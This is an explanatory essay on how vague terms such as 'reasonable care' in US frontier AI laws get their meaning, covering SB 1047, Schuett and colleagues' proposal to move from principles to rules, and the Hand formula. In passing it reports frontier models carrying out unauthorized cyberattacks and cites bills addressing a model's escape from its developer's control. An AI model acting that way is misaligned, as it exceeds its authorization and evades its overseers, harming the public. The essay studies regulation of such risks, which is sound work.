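# Open-ended standards in frontier AI law and who decides what they mean

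## Rules, open-ended standards and who fills them in

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) defined frontier models as highly capable foundation models (models that learn from broad data and that developers can adapt to many tasks) whose dangerous capabilities could pose severe risks to public safety. They argued for regulating these models separately because dangerous capabilities can arise unexpectedly, developers find it hard to prevent misuse once a model is in wide use, and the capabilities can spread quickly to other people. They thought that no model deployed at the time had such dangerous capabilities. By December 2026, the Associated Press, in *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), was describing models that solve complex,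 multistep problems on their own and that had carried out unauthorized cyberattacks.

California, New York and Illinois have passed frontier AI laws. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has been in effect since January 2026, New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028, according to *United States: Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*, a survey by Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie. The three states' laws centre on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank. Several bipartisan bills are before Congress, but it has passed none, and the accord that six technology executives signed with President Trump in September 2026 is voluntary.

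Legislation on frontier AI mixes exact numbers with words such as "reasonable" and "serious". Such words leave far more to decide later than numbers do, and the statute may not make clear who decides.

### Two ends of a scale

A rule is a legal requirement whose content the lawmaker fixes before anyone acts. An open-ended standard is a requirement whose content is settled largely when someone applies it. For example, a speed limit of 70 miles per hour is a rule, and a duty to drive at a reasonable speed is an open-ended standard. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992), an economic analysis of the choice between them, distinguishes the two by whether the law gets its content before or after people act.

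Both rules and open-ended standards appear in definitions of which AI models a law should cover. The FRONTIER Act, a bill pending in the US House of Representatives, covers only developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports. That threshold is a rule, so a developer can estimate the number of operations before training starts and know whether the bill would apply. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in October 2023 and President Trump later revoked, contained a numerical definition and an open-ended one that referred to models with "high levels of performance at tasks that pose a serious risk to security". Two competent people could examine the same model and disagree about whether its performance was "high" or the risk "serious".

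*Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* explains that training compute is a proxy for a model's capabilities, which are themselves a proxy for risk. Better algorithms can produce a highly capable model with less computing power than the law's compute threshold, in which case the law would not cover it.

Most requirements fall somewhere between these extremes. In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) call open-ended standards "principles" and give examples from different points on the scale. A duty to make frontier AI systems "safe and secure" is at the open-ended end. A duty to evaluate each model for dangerous capabilities before release is more specific, and they count it as a possible rule, but it still leaves open what is dangerous and how thorough the evaluation must be. A duty to follow a named test protocol leaves much less open. Schuett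 and colleagues place each requirement on the scale separately, since one law can contain several kinds, and they note that a requirement may move along the scale as knowledge improves.

"Reasonable" is the most familiar open-ended word in law. A complete list could not replace it because, as *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI* (2024) points out, nobody can write down in advance every reasonable action for every situation. The word also doesn't mean "usual", since a reasonable driver would not text at the wheel even though the average driver may occasionally do so.

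### What one sentence leaves open

Suppose a statute on frontier AI imposes only one duty on developers, to take reasonable precautions and evaluate risks fairly. Nothing else in the statute explains those words, which leaves at least five questions open.

- Which harms count? Deaths from a biological weapon probably do. Fraud, job losses and defamation are less clear.
- How probable must a harm be before a developer has to guard against it, and over what period?
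- How much must a developer spend, or how long must it delay a release, to reduce the risk?
- Whose tests count: the developer's own, a government institute's or an outside laboratory's?
- Who judges whether the evaluation was fair, and does "fair" mean honest, independent or technically sound?

What an open-ended standard requires can depend on who interprets it. Suppose a developer could delay a release for further testing at a cost of $50 million, and the delay would remove a small chance of $10 billion in damage. If the chance is one in 1,000, the expected loss is $10 million and the delay costs more than it saves. If the chance is one in 100, the expected loss is $100 million and the delay looks like an obvious precaution. Serious people could arrive at either estimate if, as Schuett and colleagues assume, the risks of frontier systems are poorly understood and change quickly. Whoever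 has authority to choose the probability therefore in effect decides what the statute requires, although comparing expected costs is only one way to interpret "reasonable".

A legislature could answer more of these questions in the text. Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, has shared with members of Congress a draft federal bill that does so in part. *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), by the law firm Baker Botts, explains that the government could block a model only over a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control, and the Department of Commerce would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington. The draft specifies the harms, their size and who decides, but not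 how probable a harm must be to count as "foreseeable" or how soon it must be expected to count as "near-term". Outside evaluators would also have 72 hours to report an "imminent" risk, but the word leaves unclear when the 72 hours would start.

### Five possible deciders

**An agency making rules.** An agency with rulemaking power can turn the example sentence into something close to a set of rules. It publishes a draft, takes comments and issues a final text, which might list the harms that count, name a test protocol and require a second team to repeat the tests. Developers then learn the meaning before they have to comply, if the agency finishes in time. In *Fair notice and the nondelegation doctrine*, an essay from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, Tuli (2026) objects that an agency may take years, during which companies know that obligations are coming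 but not what they will be. Developers, researchers and the public can contest the draft through comments. Developers can challenge the final rule in court, as can anyone else it affects closely enough to give them a right to sue.

**An agency or attorney general can enforce the standard case by case**, without anyone issuing general rules or guidance. An attorney general who thinks a developer tested too little investigates, files a complaint and asks for a penalty. Other developers learn from the case what "reasonable" means on similar facts, but have to guess what it means on others. Setting the standard this late has some advantage. *Rules and Standards When Compliance Costs Are Private Information* models a regulator that sets the required level of care only after firms have taken their first steps. Those steps give the regulator information about compliance costs, so it can set a more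 appropriate requirement, but firms that misjudged the level must then pay to adjust.

The accused developer can contest the enforcer's reading before a judge. If the developer settles, no judge has to rule on what the standard means, and competitors and the public usually have little say in the settlement's terms. Enforcers can also announce their reading in guidance, which they can revise quickly. Courts sometimes object. Tuli cites *Christopher v. SmithKline Beecham*, in which the Supreme Court refused to defer to a Labor Department interpretation that would have caused regulated companies "unfair surprise".

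When an open-ended standard is left to the courts, an injured person may sue the developer for damages, and a judge or jury then decides whether the developer's precautions were reasonable. The ruling may come years after the developer made its choices, and for a catastrophe it comes after the event the statute was meant to prevent. Both sides can bring evidence and appeal, but people outside the lawsuit have little influence on a ruling that may guide later cases.

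A developer sued for negligence could lose even if it did what its competitors do. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) draws this lesson from a 1932 case in which a US appeals court held tugboat owners responsible for lacking working radios, even though the industry had not generally adopted them. The paper applies the lesson to a plan that the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US federal agency, recommended in its 2024 guidance on generative AI. Many frontier developers do not appear to follow that recommendation, but a court might still find that the omission breached their duty of care. This argument about what courts may do rests on a precedent from a very different industry.

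**The developer in its own documents.** The developer always interprets the standard first, because it has to act before an agency or a judge reviews what it did. Some laws make this interpretation a formal step by requiring the developer to publish a frontier AI framework, which explains how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk. Outsiders can then read the developer's interpretation, which may change in the next version. If the law does not require publication, they may never learn how the developer interprets the standard.

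Outsiders can criticise a framework in public, but they have a right to comment on a draft or ask a court for a stricter threshold only if the statute grants it. If the statute requires only that a developer follow its own framework, an enforcer can hold the developer only to what it wrote. Schuett and colleagues list accountability gaps among the disadvantages of leaving interpretation to the regulated company, because doing so shifts part of the responsibility for meeting the law's objective to that company.

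A private auditor asked to certify "reasonable precautions" must first choose something to measure them against. It may write its own criteria or borrow a standards organisation's technical standard, a detailed specification that is often much closer to a rule than to an open-ended standard. The developer learns what the phrase means when the auditor shares its criteria or, at worst, when it delivers its findings. The developer can dispute those findings with the auditor and, where the law lets it choose, hire a different one next time. The public can contest the findings only if the report is public and some authority has the power to reconsider it.

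When an auditor checks whether a company followed its own framework, the company decides what "reasonable" means, but an auditor who has to check whether the framework was good enough makes that decision instead.

### Vague wording, express grants and silence

People debating open-ended laws often conflate three separate features of a statute: vague wording, express grants of rulemaking power, and silence. Wording such as "reasonable precautions" is vague regardless of who applies it. An express grant of rulemaking power is a clause that names an agency and authorises it to make binding rules. A statute is silent on a point when it has no provision about it, such as whose tests count or which body may issue rules.

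Even a quite precisely worded law can expressly give an agency power to fill in details. The final version of SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have let a state agency set and adjust the compute thresholds in an otherwise rigid definition. Executive Order 14110 gave the Department of Commerce more discretion, directing it to define, and regularly update, the technical conditions that would trigger reporting duties. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* contrasts the state agency's proposed power to change a number with the department's power to choose what to measure.

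Vague wording does not by itself give a regulator the power to define it. If a statute contains only the example sentence, and no other law fills the gap, no agency can issue binding rules on what "reasonable" means. Developers act on their own reading, and courts review that reading only if someone with the right to sue does so. An attorney general with enforcement power can influence the meaning by choosing which cases to bring, but still has to persuade a judge. Anyone who objects that a vague duty empowers a regulator therefore has to identify the clause that does so.

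This distinction used to be less clear in US federal law. Under *Chevron* deference, federal courts generally accepted an agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous statute it administered, so vague wording could give the agency some power to decide what the statute meant. The Supreme Court ended the doctrine in 2024. Congress can still give agencies discretion, but ambiguity alone no longer entitles their interpretations to deference.

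An interpreter has even less to work with when the statute is silent. If it never mentions outside testing, a developer can do all the testing itself and argue that the legislature asked for nothing else. A court might answer that a "fair" evaluation needs some independence. No provision would settle the question, although the legislature could have written one.

### The worries and the legal limits

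A legislature delegates when it leaves to someone else, expressly or by silence, a choice it could have made itself. Delegation raises concerns about democratic consent, because voters elected the legislature, not the official, judge or company that makes the choice. It also raises concerns about fair notice, because a developer may not learn what the law required until it faces a penalty. Enforcement can become arbitrary if an official pursues one company but not another for the same conduct. Industry can also capture the process, for example by dominating the organisation that writes the technical standards.

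Legislatures accept these risks mainly to gain expertise and speed. Agencies can usually build deeper knowledge of a technical field than legislators, and they can amend a regulation more easily than a legislature can amend a statute. Developers often know more about their own models than either, which is one reason Schuett and colleagues favour broad principles at first. The slower process of passing a statute gives the result more democratic legitimacy and protects it from some of the legal challenges that can defeat a regulation.

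Courts limit this transfer of power through several doctrines. The nondelegation doctrine forbids a legislature to hand over its lawmaking power without adequate direction, which US federal courts call an "intelligible principle" when they require it from Congress. Courts also limit private delegation, the transfer of public decisions to bodies such as auditors and standards organisations. Under the void-for-vagueness doctrine, a court can strike down a law that is too unclear to give fair notice or to restrain its enforcers. In judicial review, a court examines whether an agency acted within its powers, followed the required procedure and gave adequate reasons.

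Tuli argues that the vagueness and nondelegation doctrines address overlapping harms, although vagueness belongs to due process and nondelegation to the separation of powers. Both doctrines mainly help companies that object to what the state requires of them, and neither offers an obvious remedy to a member of the public who thinks a developer has interpreted "reasonable" too leniently.

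## The proposal to start with broad principles and move to rules

Schuett and colleagues make the fullest case for open-ended standards in frontier AI law, in a 2024 chapter that they revised in August 2025. They recommend that legislators begin with broad duties and that regulators closely watch how developers carry them out. Over time, they think, the law should probably become more rule-based. They don't propose self-regulation, because they expect market incentives to push developers to underinvest in safety. They also warn that a frontier system might cause more harm than its developer could pay for in compensation.

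### Two questions about each requirement

For each requirement, Schuett and colleagues ask how specific it should be at most. A requirement that goes beyond this limit would burden developers needlessly or fail to achieve its purpose. The limit depends on four things:

- how well experts understand the risk
- whether anyone knows what behaviour would reduce it
- how much legal certainty matters
- how closely developers' incentives match the purpose of the requirement

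They then ask who should specify the requirement: the legislature, a regulator or a standards organisation. The job should go to a body that has the expertise and information, can update the requirement as often as necessary and has suitable incentives. It also matters whether a higher body can supervise a lower one. A regulator that could not take the decision back might hesitate to leave important details to a standards organisation dominated by industry.

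Schuett and colleagues apply these questions to nine safety practices that the UK government listed before its 2023 AI Safety Summit. The answers differ, for example, between model evaluations and the security of model weights.

Model evaluations test a model's capabilities, including dangerous ones. Schuett and colleagues think the law should require them only in broad terms for now, because the science is young and best practices do not yet exist. The hardest part is elicitation, or drawing out abilities that a model does not show in ordinary use, for example by giving it tools or training it further. The broadest version of the duty would require developers to use "adequate methods" of testing. A somewhat more specific version would name the types of capability to test and require developers to involve independent third parties and use the results in release decisions. The most specific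 version would prescribe the whole testing regime.

Schuett and colleagues would in effect let only developers specify the tests, because developers employ the best technical staff and know which elicitation techniques work on their own models, and the best technique can differ between models. They therefore want even voluntary technical standards on evaluations to stay broad.

Model weights are the numbers that a model learns in training. A thief who copies them can remove the model's safeguards and use its capabilities for a fraction of the training cost. Schuett and colleagues place security requirements near the middle of the scale. Security depends heavily on implementation details, and experts are unsure which AI-specific attacks are feasible. However, national security agencies know a great deal about sophisticated attackers, including foreign states, and experts have drafted fairly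 prescriptive guidelines. Regulators and standards organisations could draw on that knowledge to specify what developers must do.

Expertise explains most of the difference between these two answers. Schuett and colleagues give less attention to incentives, although they list them as a consideration. When they discuss what developers should report to governments, they treat the gap between company and public interests as a reason for specific requirements. They do not mention that gap when discussing evaluations, even though a developer that chooses its own tests has an interest in passing them.

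### Three recommendations and seven assumptions

Schuett and colleagues recommend that policymakers initially require developers to follow high-level principles, such as reducing risks "to an acceptable level". Some requirements, including what developers must report, could be specific from the start.

Their second recommendation is close oversight by regulators and independent third parties. Regulators would need information, powers to investigate and enough discretion to correct a company's practices. Before each release, they might require a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Some regulators might work permanently in developers' offices. The third recommendation is to build regulators' capacity urgently, so that they can eventually judge a safety case or a company's safety policy without outside help.

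The recommendations rest on seven assumptions:

- A: Experts understand the risks of frontier AI poorly, and the risks change quickly.
- B: Many safety practices are still new, so it is often unclear what behaviour would best reduce a risk.
- C: Developers are best placed to innovate on safety practices.
- D: Developers' incentives do not match the public interest.
- E: Regulators have limited expertise and limited access to information.
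- F: Regulators are better placed to assess a company's practices than to write detailed rules.
- G: Developers can handle regulatory uncertainty, since they are few, large and rich.

Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that assumption D does not clearly favour either approach. A company that cannot be trusted to interpret a broad duty may also look for loopholes in a narrow rule. Schuett and colleagues instead use D to argue for oversight, so their proposal depends heavily on the quality of the overseers. They accept that a more rule-heavy approach might be better if one or more of the assumptions is wrong.

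### When a rule is worth writing

Kaplow (1992) compares the effort of working out in advance what the law requires with the effort of doing so later. A rule is harder to write because the lawmaker has to gather the information first. An open-ended standard is easy to write, but developers, regulators and courts must work out its meaning each time they apply it.

Suppose a rule costs 10 units to write and 1 unit each time it is used, meaning each time someone has to decide what it requires for a particular model. A standard costs 2 units to write and 3 units per use. After *n* uses, the rule has cost 10 + *n* and the standard 2 + 3*n*. Both have cost 14 after four uses. The standard is cheaper if there are fewer uses than that, and the rule is cheaper if there are more.

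If technical progress forces the lawmaker to write *v* versions of the rule at 10 units each, while the standard's wording stays the same, the break-even point rises to 5*v* − 1 uses.

| Uses | Versions of the rule | Cost of the rule | Cost of the standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 12 | 8 |
| 4 | 1 | 14 | 14 |
| 10 | 1 | 20 | 32 |
| 10 | 3 | 40 | 32 |

Whether a standard costs less than a rule for frontier AI depends on how often the requirement is applied and how often the rule must be rewritten. Frontier AI has few developers and changes quickly, and both facts seem to favour a standard. Suppose four developers each release one major model a year, so the requirement is applied 20 times over five years. The standard costs 62 units, compared with 70 for a rule that the regulator rewrites every year and 30 for a rule that lasts all five years. A small number of developers may also apply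 the requirement many times. If each of the four had to apply it to three models a year, the standard would cost 182 units over five years and the rule only 110, even with annual rewriting.

These totals don't show who pays. If developers bear the cost of each use, the regulator spends 2 units to write a standard and 10 to write a rule. It may have little financial reason to replace the standard with a rule, although developers would have a reason to ask for one.

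The calculation also assumes that the two requirements prevent harm equally well, which may not be true. Kaplow argues that people are more likely to follow a rule they can easily look up than an open-ended standard. This matters a great deal when the harm is catastrophic, because a court cannot undo it by explaining the standard later. But developers who follow a mistaken rule may also cause harm.

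Kaplow's later restatement, *General Characteristics of Rules* (2012), distinguishes how detailed a law is from when the details are set. A regulator could therefore issue a simple rule early, such as a ban on releasing a model without an outside evaluation, and leave the evaluation method open.

### The financial regulator's experience

The best-known attempt to regulate a complex industry through broad principles was in British finance. The Financial Services Authority, then the UK's financial regulator, explained in an April 2007 paper how it would put principles-based regulation into practice. US Treasury Secretary Hank Paulson suggested that the United States move towards the British approach. Later that year, customers rushed to withdraw their savings from Northern Rock, a mortgage bank the authority supervised. A parliamentary committee found a "substantial failure of regulation".

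That failure is weaker evidence against broad principles than it looks. Black (2008) reports in *Forms and Paradoxes of Principles Based Regulation* that the committee criticised how the authority operated its risk-based model, a separate approach to supervision. The authority had also never relied on principles alone, and its handbook of rules and guidance still ran to several thousand pages. Black (2010) writes in *The Rise, Fall and Fate of Principles Based Regulation* that detailed rules did not do particularly well in the financial crisis either. The authority nevertheless dropped the principles-based label after the crisis and began to speak of "outcome based regulation".

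Black's account of how principles work in practice is more useful for frontier AI law than the crisis itself. She identifies seven paradoxes, several of which concern how companies and regulators behave when the law is broad. Principles give a firm room to innovate, but a firm that does not know what enforcers will accept may choose the most cautious option. Regulators also gain flexibility, but they may interpret the principles timidly, particularly if politicians give little support to tough enforcement. Principles also give a firm's compliance staff a larger role and can overload them.

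Two more of the paradoxes are about understanding. A principle can make a requirement's purpose clearer to some people but harder for others, especially lawyers, to interpret, and it can help or hinder communication between regulator and firm. Black also argues that principles can encourage an ethical culture, but that they require firms to take a risk-based approach to compliance, which can stifle that culture. In the last paradox, principles can help build trust between a regulator and the firms it supervises, but they work only if much of that trust already exists. Black adds that detailed rules do not necessarily avoid these problems.

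Trust is difficult to reconcile with assumption D. Schuett and colleagues want close oversight because developers' interests diverge from the public's, whereas Black thinks a full principles-based regime needs firms that want to do more than the minimum. Strict enforcement might make up for missing trust. But if a regulator punishes every minor breach, Black expects firms to demand detailed rules so that they know where the boundaries are, and the principles will not survive. This is one way rules could come later. Lenient enforcement would remove the pressure for detailed rules but leave the firms' own interpretations in place.

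### The British duty on workplace safety

An open-ended standard can last for decades if other parts of the law support it. The Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 requires British employers to ensure their employees' health, safety and welfare "so far as is reasonably practicable". The Court of Appeal had already interpreted this phrase in an earlier mining law, holding in *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949) that an employer may omit a precaution only if its cost in money, time and trouble is grossly disproportionate to the risk.

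This test is stricter than an even comparison of costs and benefits. The developer in the previous section could spend $50 million on a delay to avoid an expected loss of $10 million. An even comparison would let it release the model. Under the British test, a court would have to decide whether five to one is grossly disproportionate, and the developer might lose. The court would still need an estimate of the probability of harm, which is much harder to produce for a new AI model than for a familiar danger such as a collapsing mine roof.

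Under the 1974 Act, an accused employer must also prove that it could not reasonably have done more. Ministers can add detailed regulations under the general duty, and the safety regulator can issue approved codes of practice. An employer that ignores a relevant code must show that it complied another way. British law thus added detailed requirements while keeping the broad duty. Courts have also had more influence in health and safety than in finance. Black notes that the financial regulator had extensive enforcement powers of its own, whereas in health and safety, until shortly before she wrote, prosecution was often the only way to impose a formal sanction.

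UK law goes further for some especially dangerous activities and requires safety cases. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) write in *Safety cases for frontier AI* that operators of petrochemical plants and railways cannot get a licence until a regulator approves their safety case. The approach spread after accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, when critics complained that design rules did not make companies assess the safety of the whole system. Most practitioners consider safety cases effective, but Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence for this.

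### Three assumptions in doubt

The case for letting developers choose their own methods depends on assumption C, that they are best placed to innovate on safety. Schuett and colleagues point out that developers employ many of the leading safety researchers, pay more than other research institutions and can give staff unrestricted access to models. They cite reinforcement learning from human feedback, a way of training models on people's judgements of their answers, as a safety technique that a developer invented. Frontier models have carried out unauthorized cyberattacks, which suggests that some developers' precautions were inadequate but does not show that anyone else would have invented better ones.

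Schuett and colleagues expect a broad duty to encourage companies to invest in new safety practices, but Black's work suggests that firms unsure what the duty requires may instead copy whatever seems legally safest. If regulators accept common industry practice as adequate, a developer gains little legally from doing better than its competitors.

Model evaluations are a difficult case for Assumption F, that regulators can judge practices they could not have prescribed, even though reviewing work is often easier than doing it. Suppose a developer reports that its model cannot help with a serious cyberattack. A reviewer can check whether the argument is coherent and whether the tests covered the relevant tasks. But judging whether better elicitation would have revealed the ability requires much of the knowledge that, on Schuett and colleagues' own account, only the developer has. Buhl and colleagues,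 who include Schuett, Anderljung and Koessler, accept that an inadequate safety case might sometimes pass review, and they list the capacity to review safety cases effectively among what developers and regulators still have to build.

The state frontier AI laws are so new that US law has so far provided little experience for testing F. Their slow start also bears on whether regulators will build capacity in time, a task that Schuett and colleagues called urgent in 2024. They expected US agencies to write quite specific reporting requirements under President Biden's executive order on AI, but President Trump has since revoked the order and Congress has not replaced it. The states have done more, but Illinois's outside audits will begin only four years after the chapter first appeared. The proposal also does not address the risk that capacity built under an executive order can disappear when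 a new president takes office.

### If the rules never come

The most serious objection to the proposal is that nothing in it requires the move from principles to rules. Schuett and colleagues say that a more rule-based approach might be preferable if adequate safety measures exist and policymakers can put them into words, if others can innovate on safety as well as developers can, and if legal certainty becomes a key objective. They set no deadline and don't say who must decide whether these conditions hold. Until someone decides, developers and regulators determine in practice how much risk is acceptable, and the public may never see how they did it.

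Starting with principles could even delay the move to rules. Buhl and colleagues concede that regulators may develop less expertise of their own, and rely more on industry for information, when they don't have to specify adequate practices themselves. Regulators need that expertise to write good rules later. The proposal also has limited historical support. Schuett and colleagues describe how US nuclear regulation began with specific rules and moved towards broader principles from the 1990s, the reverse of the path they recommend for AI. They explain that nuclear regulators started with more expertise than industry because the military had developed the technology. The comparison therefore doesn't refute their proposal, but it leaves them without an example of a regulator that started out knowing less than the industry and later wrote good rules for it.

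Secrecy makes the delay harder to challenge. Black finds that consultants and advisers can play a key role when regulators and firms work out what a principle means, but consumers rarely take part. Safety cases may be long, technical and partly confidential, so outsiders may be unable to tell whether a regulator reviewed them properly. A formal rulemaking at least produces a draft that anyone can read and criticise, although Buhl and colleagues warn that rulemaking may also be an easier target for lobbyists.

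Schuett and colleagues do not directly answer the objection. Their call for close oversight addresses the worry that developers will interpret a duty too leniently, but it does not ensure that rules will follow. Buhl and colleagues come closest to a reply on secrecy. They suggest that regulators could publish guidance on how they review safety cases, explain individual decisions or submit to audits themselves. These steps would help, especially if published decisions showed other developers what a duty requires. But Buhl and colleagues present them as optional, so a regulator that preferred to work in private could decline to take them.

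A legislature could make such steps compulsory in the original statute by requiring the regulator to publish its reasons, review each broad duty by a fixed date, and then either propose a rule or explain why one would still be premature. The public would then have a set date on which to ask for good rules, although the requirement would not guarantee them.

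## California's SB 1047 and the duty of reasonable care

California's legislature passed SB 1047 in 2024, after State Senator Scott Wiener introduced it that February. The bill would have imposed a broad duty of reasonable care on frontier developers and required a state agency to publish more specific safety guidance by January 2027 and every year after that. The Assembly passed the final version by 48 votes to 16, according to FastDemocracy's bill-tracking page, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, so no court had to interpret it.

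### What the final text required

The bill's scope depended mostly on numerical thresholds. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) defined a "covered model" as one whose training used more than 10^26 computing operations and cost more than $100 million. The bill could also cover a company that spent more than $10 million training such a model further.

The bill aimed to prevent "critical harm", which included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It also included mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, or from a model that acted with little human oversight and did what would be a serious crime if a person did it. Finally, the definition covered "other grave harms" of comparable severity. The bill did not define "mass casualties".

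The central duty was to "take reasonable care to avoid producing a covered model" that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Before training began, the developer had to write a safety and security protocol whose measures would satisfy that duty. The protocol had to be specific enough for an outsider to check whether the developer followed it. Developers therefore had to turn the open-ended standard into something close to rules for themselves, but a court could still find those rules inadequate. In *Guide to SB 1047*, a favourable reading of the nearly final bill, the blogger Zvi joked that a document ridiculing safety would have met the bill's definition of a protocol. It would have failed the separate requirement of reasonable care.

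The bill also banned a developer from releasing a covered model "if there is an unreasonable risk" that it would cause or materially enable a critical harm. This ban depended on the model's risk rather than the developer's conduct, so a developer that tested carefully but missed a serious danger might have met the duty of care and still broken the ban. New York's legislature later passed a similar ban, as Americans for Responsible Innovation noted in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025). Colorado's AI Act also used the phrase "reasonable care".

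To decide whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court would have considered four factors, all "relevant but not conclusive":

- the quality of the developer's protocol
- how faithfully the developer followed it
- whether the protocol was worse than, similar to or better than those of developers with comparably powerful models
- how rigorously the developer investigated, documented and managed the risk of critical harm

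Like the tugboat owners in the 1932 case, a developer could not have won simply by matching its competitors. The factors also left out the cost of a precaution and how much risk was acceptable. They applied only to reasonable care, so a judge would have had less help deciding when a model's risk was "unreasonable".

### The August 2024 amendments

Earlier versions of the bill gave more work to a new state office. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), an analysis of the March version, describes a Frontier Model Division in the Department of Technology that would review developers' certifications. Under these earlier versions, developers had to give "reasonable assurance" of safety. The bill stated that this "does not mean full certainty or practical certainty", as Brookings pointed out in *Misrepresentations of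 California's AI safety bill* (2024), though some opponents claimed that developers would have to prove that no possible use of a model could cause a catastrophe.

Wiener amended the bill in August. Calvin's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* describes the main changes. He wrote it for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors.

| | Before the amendments | Final text |
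|---|---|---|
| Developer's duty | Reasonable assurance | Reasonable care |
| State body | A new Frontier Model Division | The existing Government Operations Agency, under a Board of Frontier Models |
| Declarations of compliance | Sent to the division under penalty of perjury | Sent to the attorney general without that penalty |
| Criteria for auditors | Optional guidance | Binding regulations |
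| Civil penalties | Possible without harm | Only for harm or an imminent risk |

Calvin explained the change from "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care" by noting that models can behave unexpectedly and that nobody can foresee every harm. Reasonable care was also the most common standard in tort law, which lets injured people sue for compensation. Brookings thought reasonable assurance had probably demanded more of developers. It expected the change to make the bill less rigorous on safety but the law more certain.

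The Government Operations Agency would have had binding power over the compute thresholds and audit requirements, but it could only have issued guidance on how to prevent unreasonable risks. Although that guidance could have included "more specific components of, or requirements under" the developer's duties, developers would only have had to "consider" it. Supporters called the guidance voluntary in their *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*.

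The nine-member board would have had to approve the agency's regulations and guidance. The governor would have appointed five members: one from the open-source community, one from the AI industry, and one expert each in weapons of mass destruction, AI safety and the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. Legislative leaders would have chosen the other four. The bill barred members from having a financial interest in a company the board regulated.

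The amendments removed a dedicated office that would have received every certification and gained experience in judging them. Schuett and colleagues had called for regulators to develop that kind of expertise. The amendments did not clearly remove a power to define reasonable care by binding rule. Calvin lists safety guidance among the old division's main responsibilities too.

Even optional guidance could have influenced a court. *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* (Choi 2024) explains that complying with good official standards could be persuasive evidence, though not automatic proof, that a developer acted reasonably. A developer that ignored the agency's advice would probably have had to explain why its own approach was as safe.

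### From the attorney general to the courtroom

The developer would have interpreted reasonable care first, when it wrote its protocol. From January 2026, an outside auditor would have checked each year whether the developer was meeting its duties. Those duties included reasonable care, so the auditor would almost certainly have had to form an opinion on what the phrase required. The agency's audit regulations were not due until January 2027, and no court would have had to accept the auditor's opinion.

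Under the bill, only the attorney general could have sued a developer for breaching these duties. The office would have received redacted copies of the protocol and audit report, along with an annual statement of compliance, and could have requested the unredacted versions. Developers would also have had 72 hours to report safety incidents. A judge would have decided any disputed case.

The maximum civil penalty was 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used in training for a first violation, and 30 percent for later ones. For a model trained with $100 million of computing power, the maximums would have been $10 million and $30 million, compared with a critical harm of at least $500 million. A court could also have awarded damages. Penalties were available only if the violation injured someone, damaged or led to the theft of property, or created an imminent threat to public safety.

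The final text of SB 1047 limits civil penalties to cases where critical harm is imminent or has already happened, but it puts no such condition on injunctions, which are court orders to do something or stop doing it. The attorney general could therefore have asked a judge to stop a careless developer earlier, though this would have been difficult because, as Calvin notes, California courts grant injunctions only against conduct that threatens irreparable injury. Brookings wrote that the attorney general could not sue at all until critical harm was imminent, which is stricter than the final text. Marcus, who supported the bill, made a similar complaint in *Why California’s AI safety bill should (still) be signed into law*.

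A judge would have decided whether to grant an injunction. The bill contained no provision on whether a jury would hear a suit for penalties. It left existing tort law in place, so injured people could also have sued for negligence. Juries ordinarily decide what was reasonable in negligence cases but usually give no reasons for their verdicts, so other developers might have learned that one company's precautions were inadequate without learning which additional precaution would have been enough.

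### Negligence and the Hand formula

Negligence means causing harm through a lack of proper care. According to Choi, an injured person must prove that the developer owed them a duty of care, that it breached that duty, and that the breach caused an injury. Each point must be more likely true than not. Good intentions are not a defence, because the court compares the developer's conduct with what a reasonably prudent developer would have done.

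Choi thinks a court would expect an AI developer to know the techniques in common use, but not to adopt cutting-edge research that few people use in practice. This distinction is hard to apply to frontier AI, where many safety techniques are new. A promising method could remain optional because few companies have adopted it.

The best-known attempt to make "reasonable" precise comes from Learned Hand, the judge who also wrote the tugboat decision. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a barge with nobody aboard broke loose and sank. Hand compared three quantities: the burden of the precaution (*B*), the probability of harm without it (*P*) and the size of the loss (*L*). A precaution is due when

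*B* < *P* × *L*

Suppose a frontier developer could run an additional safety test for $100,000, and the harm it would prevent is $500 million, the lowest damage figure in SB 1047. Under the formula, the developer should run the test if the probability of that harm is above 1 in 5,000, because the expected harm is then more than the test costs. At a probability of 1 in 1,000, the expected harm is $500,000, so the developer should run the test. At 1 in 100,000, the expected harm is $5,000, so the test is not required.

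The simple formula assumes that the precaution removes the whole risk. If it removes only part, its cost should be compared with the reduction in expected harm. The size of the loss is also uncertain, because $500 million was the bill's minimum and a biological attack could cost far more.

| Probability | Size of harm | Share of risk removed | Expected harm avoided | Due at $100,000? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
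| 1 in 1,000 | $500 million | All | $500,000 | Yes |
| 1 in 100,000 | $500 million | All | $5,000 | No |
| 1 in 1,000 | $500 million | 10% | $50,000 | No |
| 1 in 100,000 | $50 billion | All | $500,000 | Yes |

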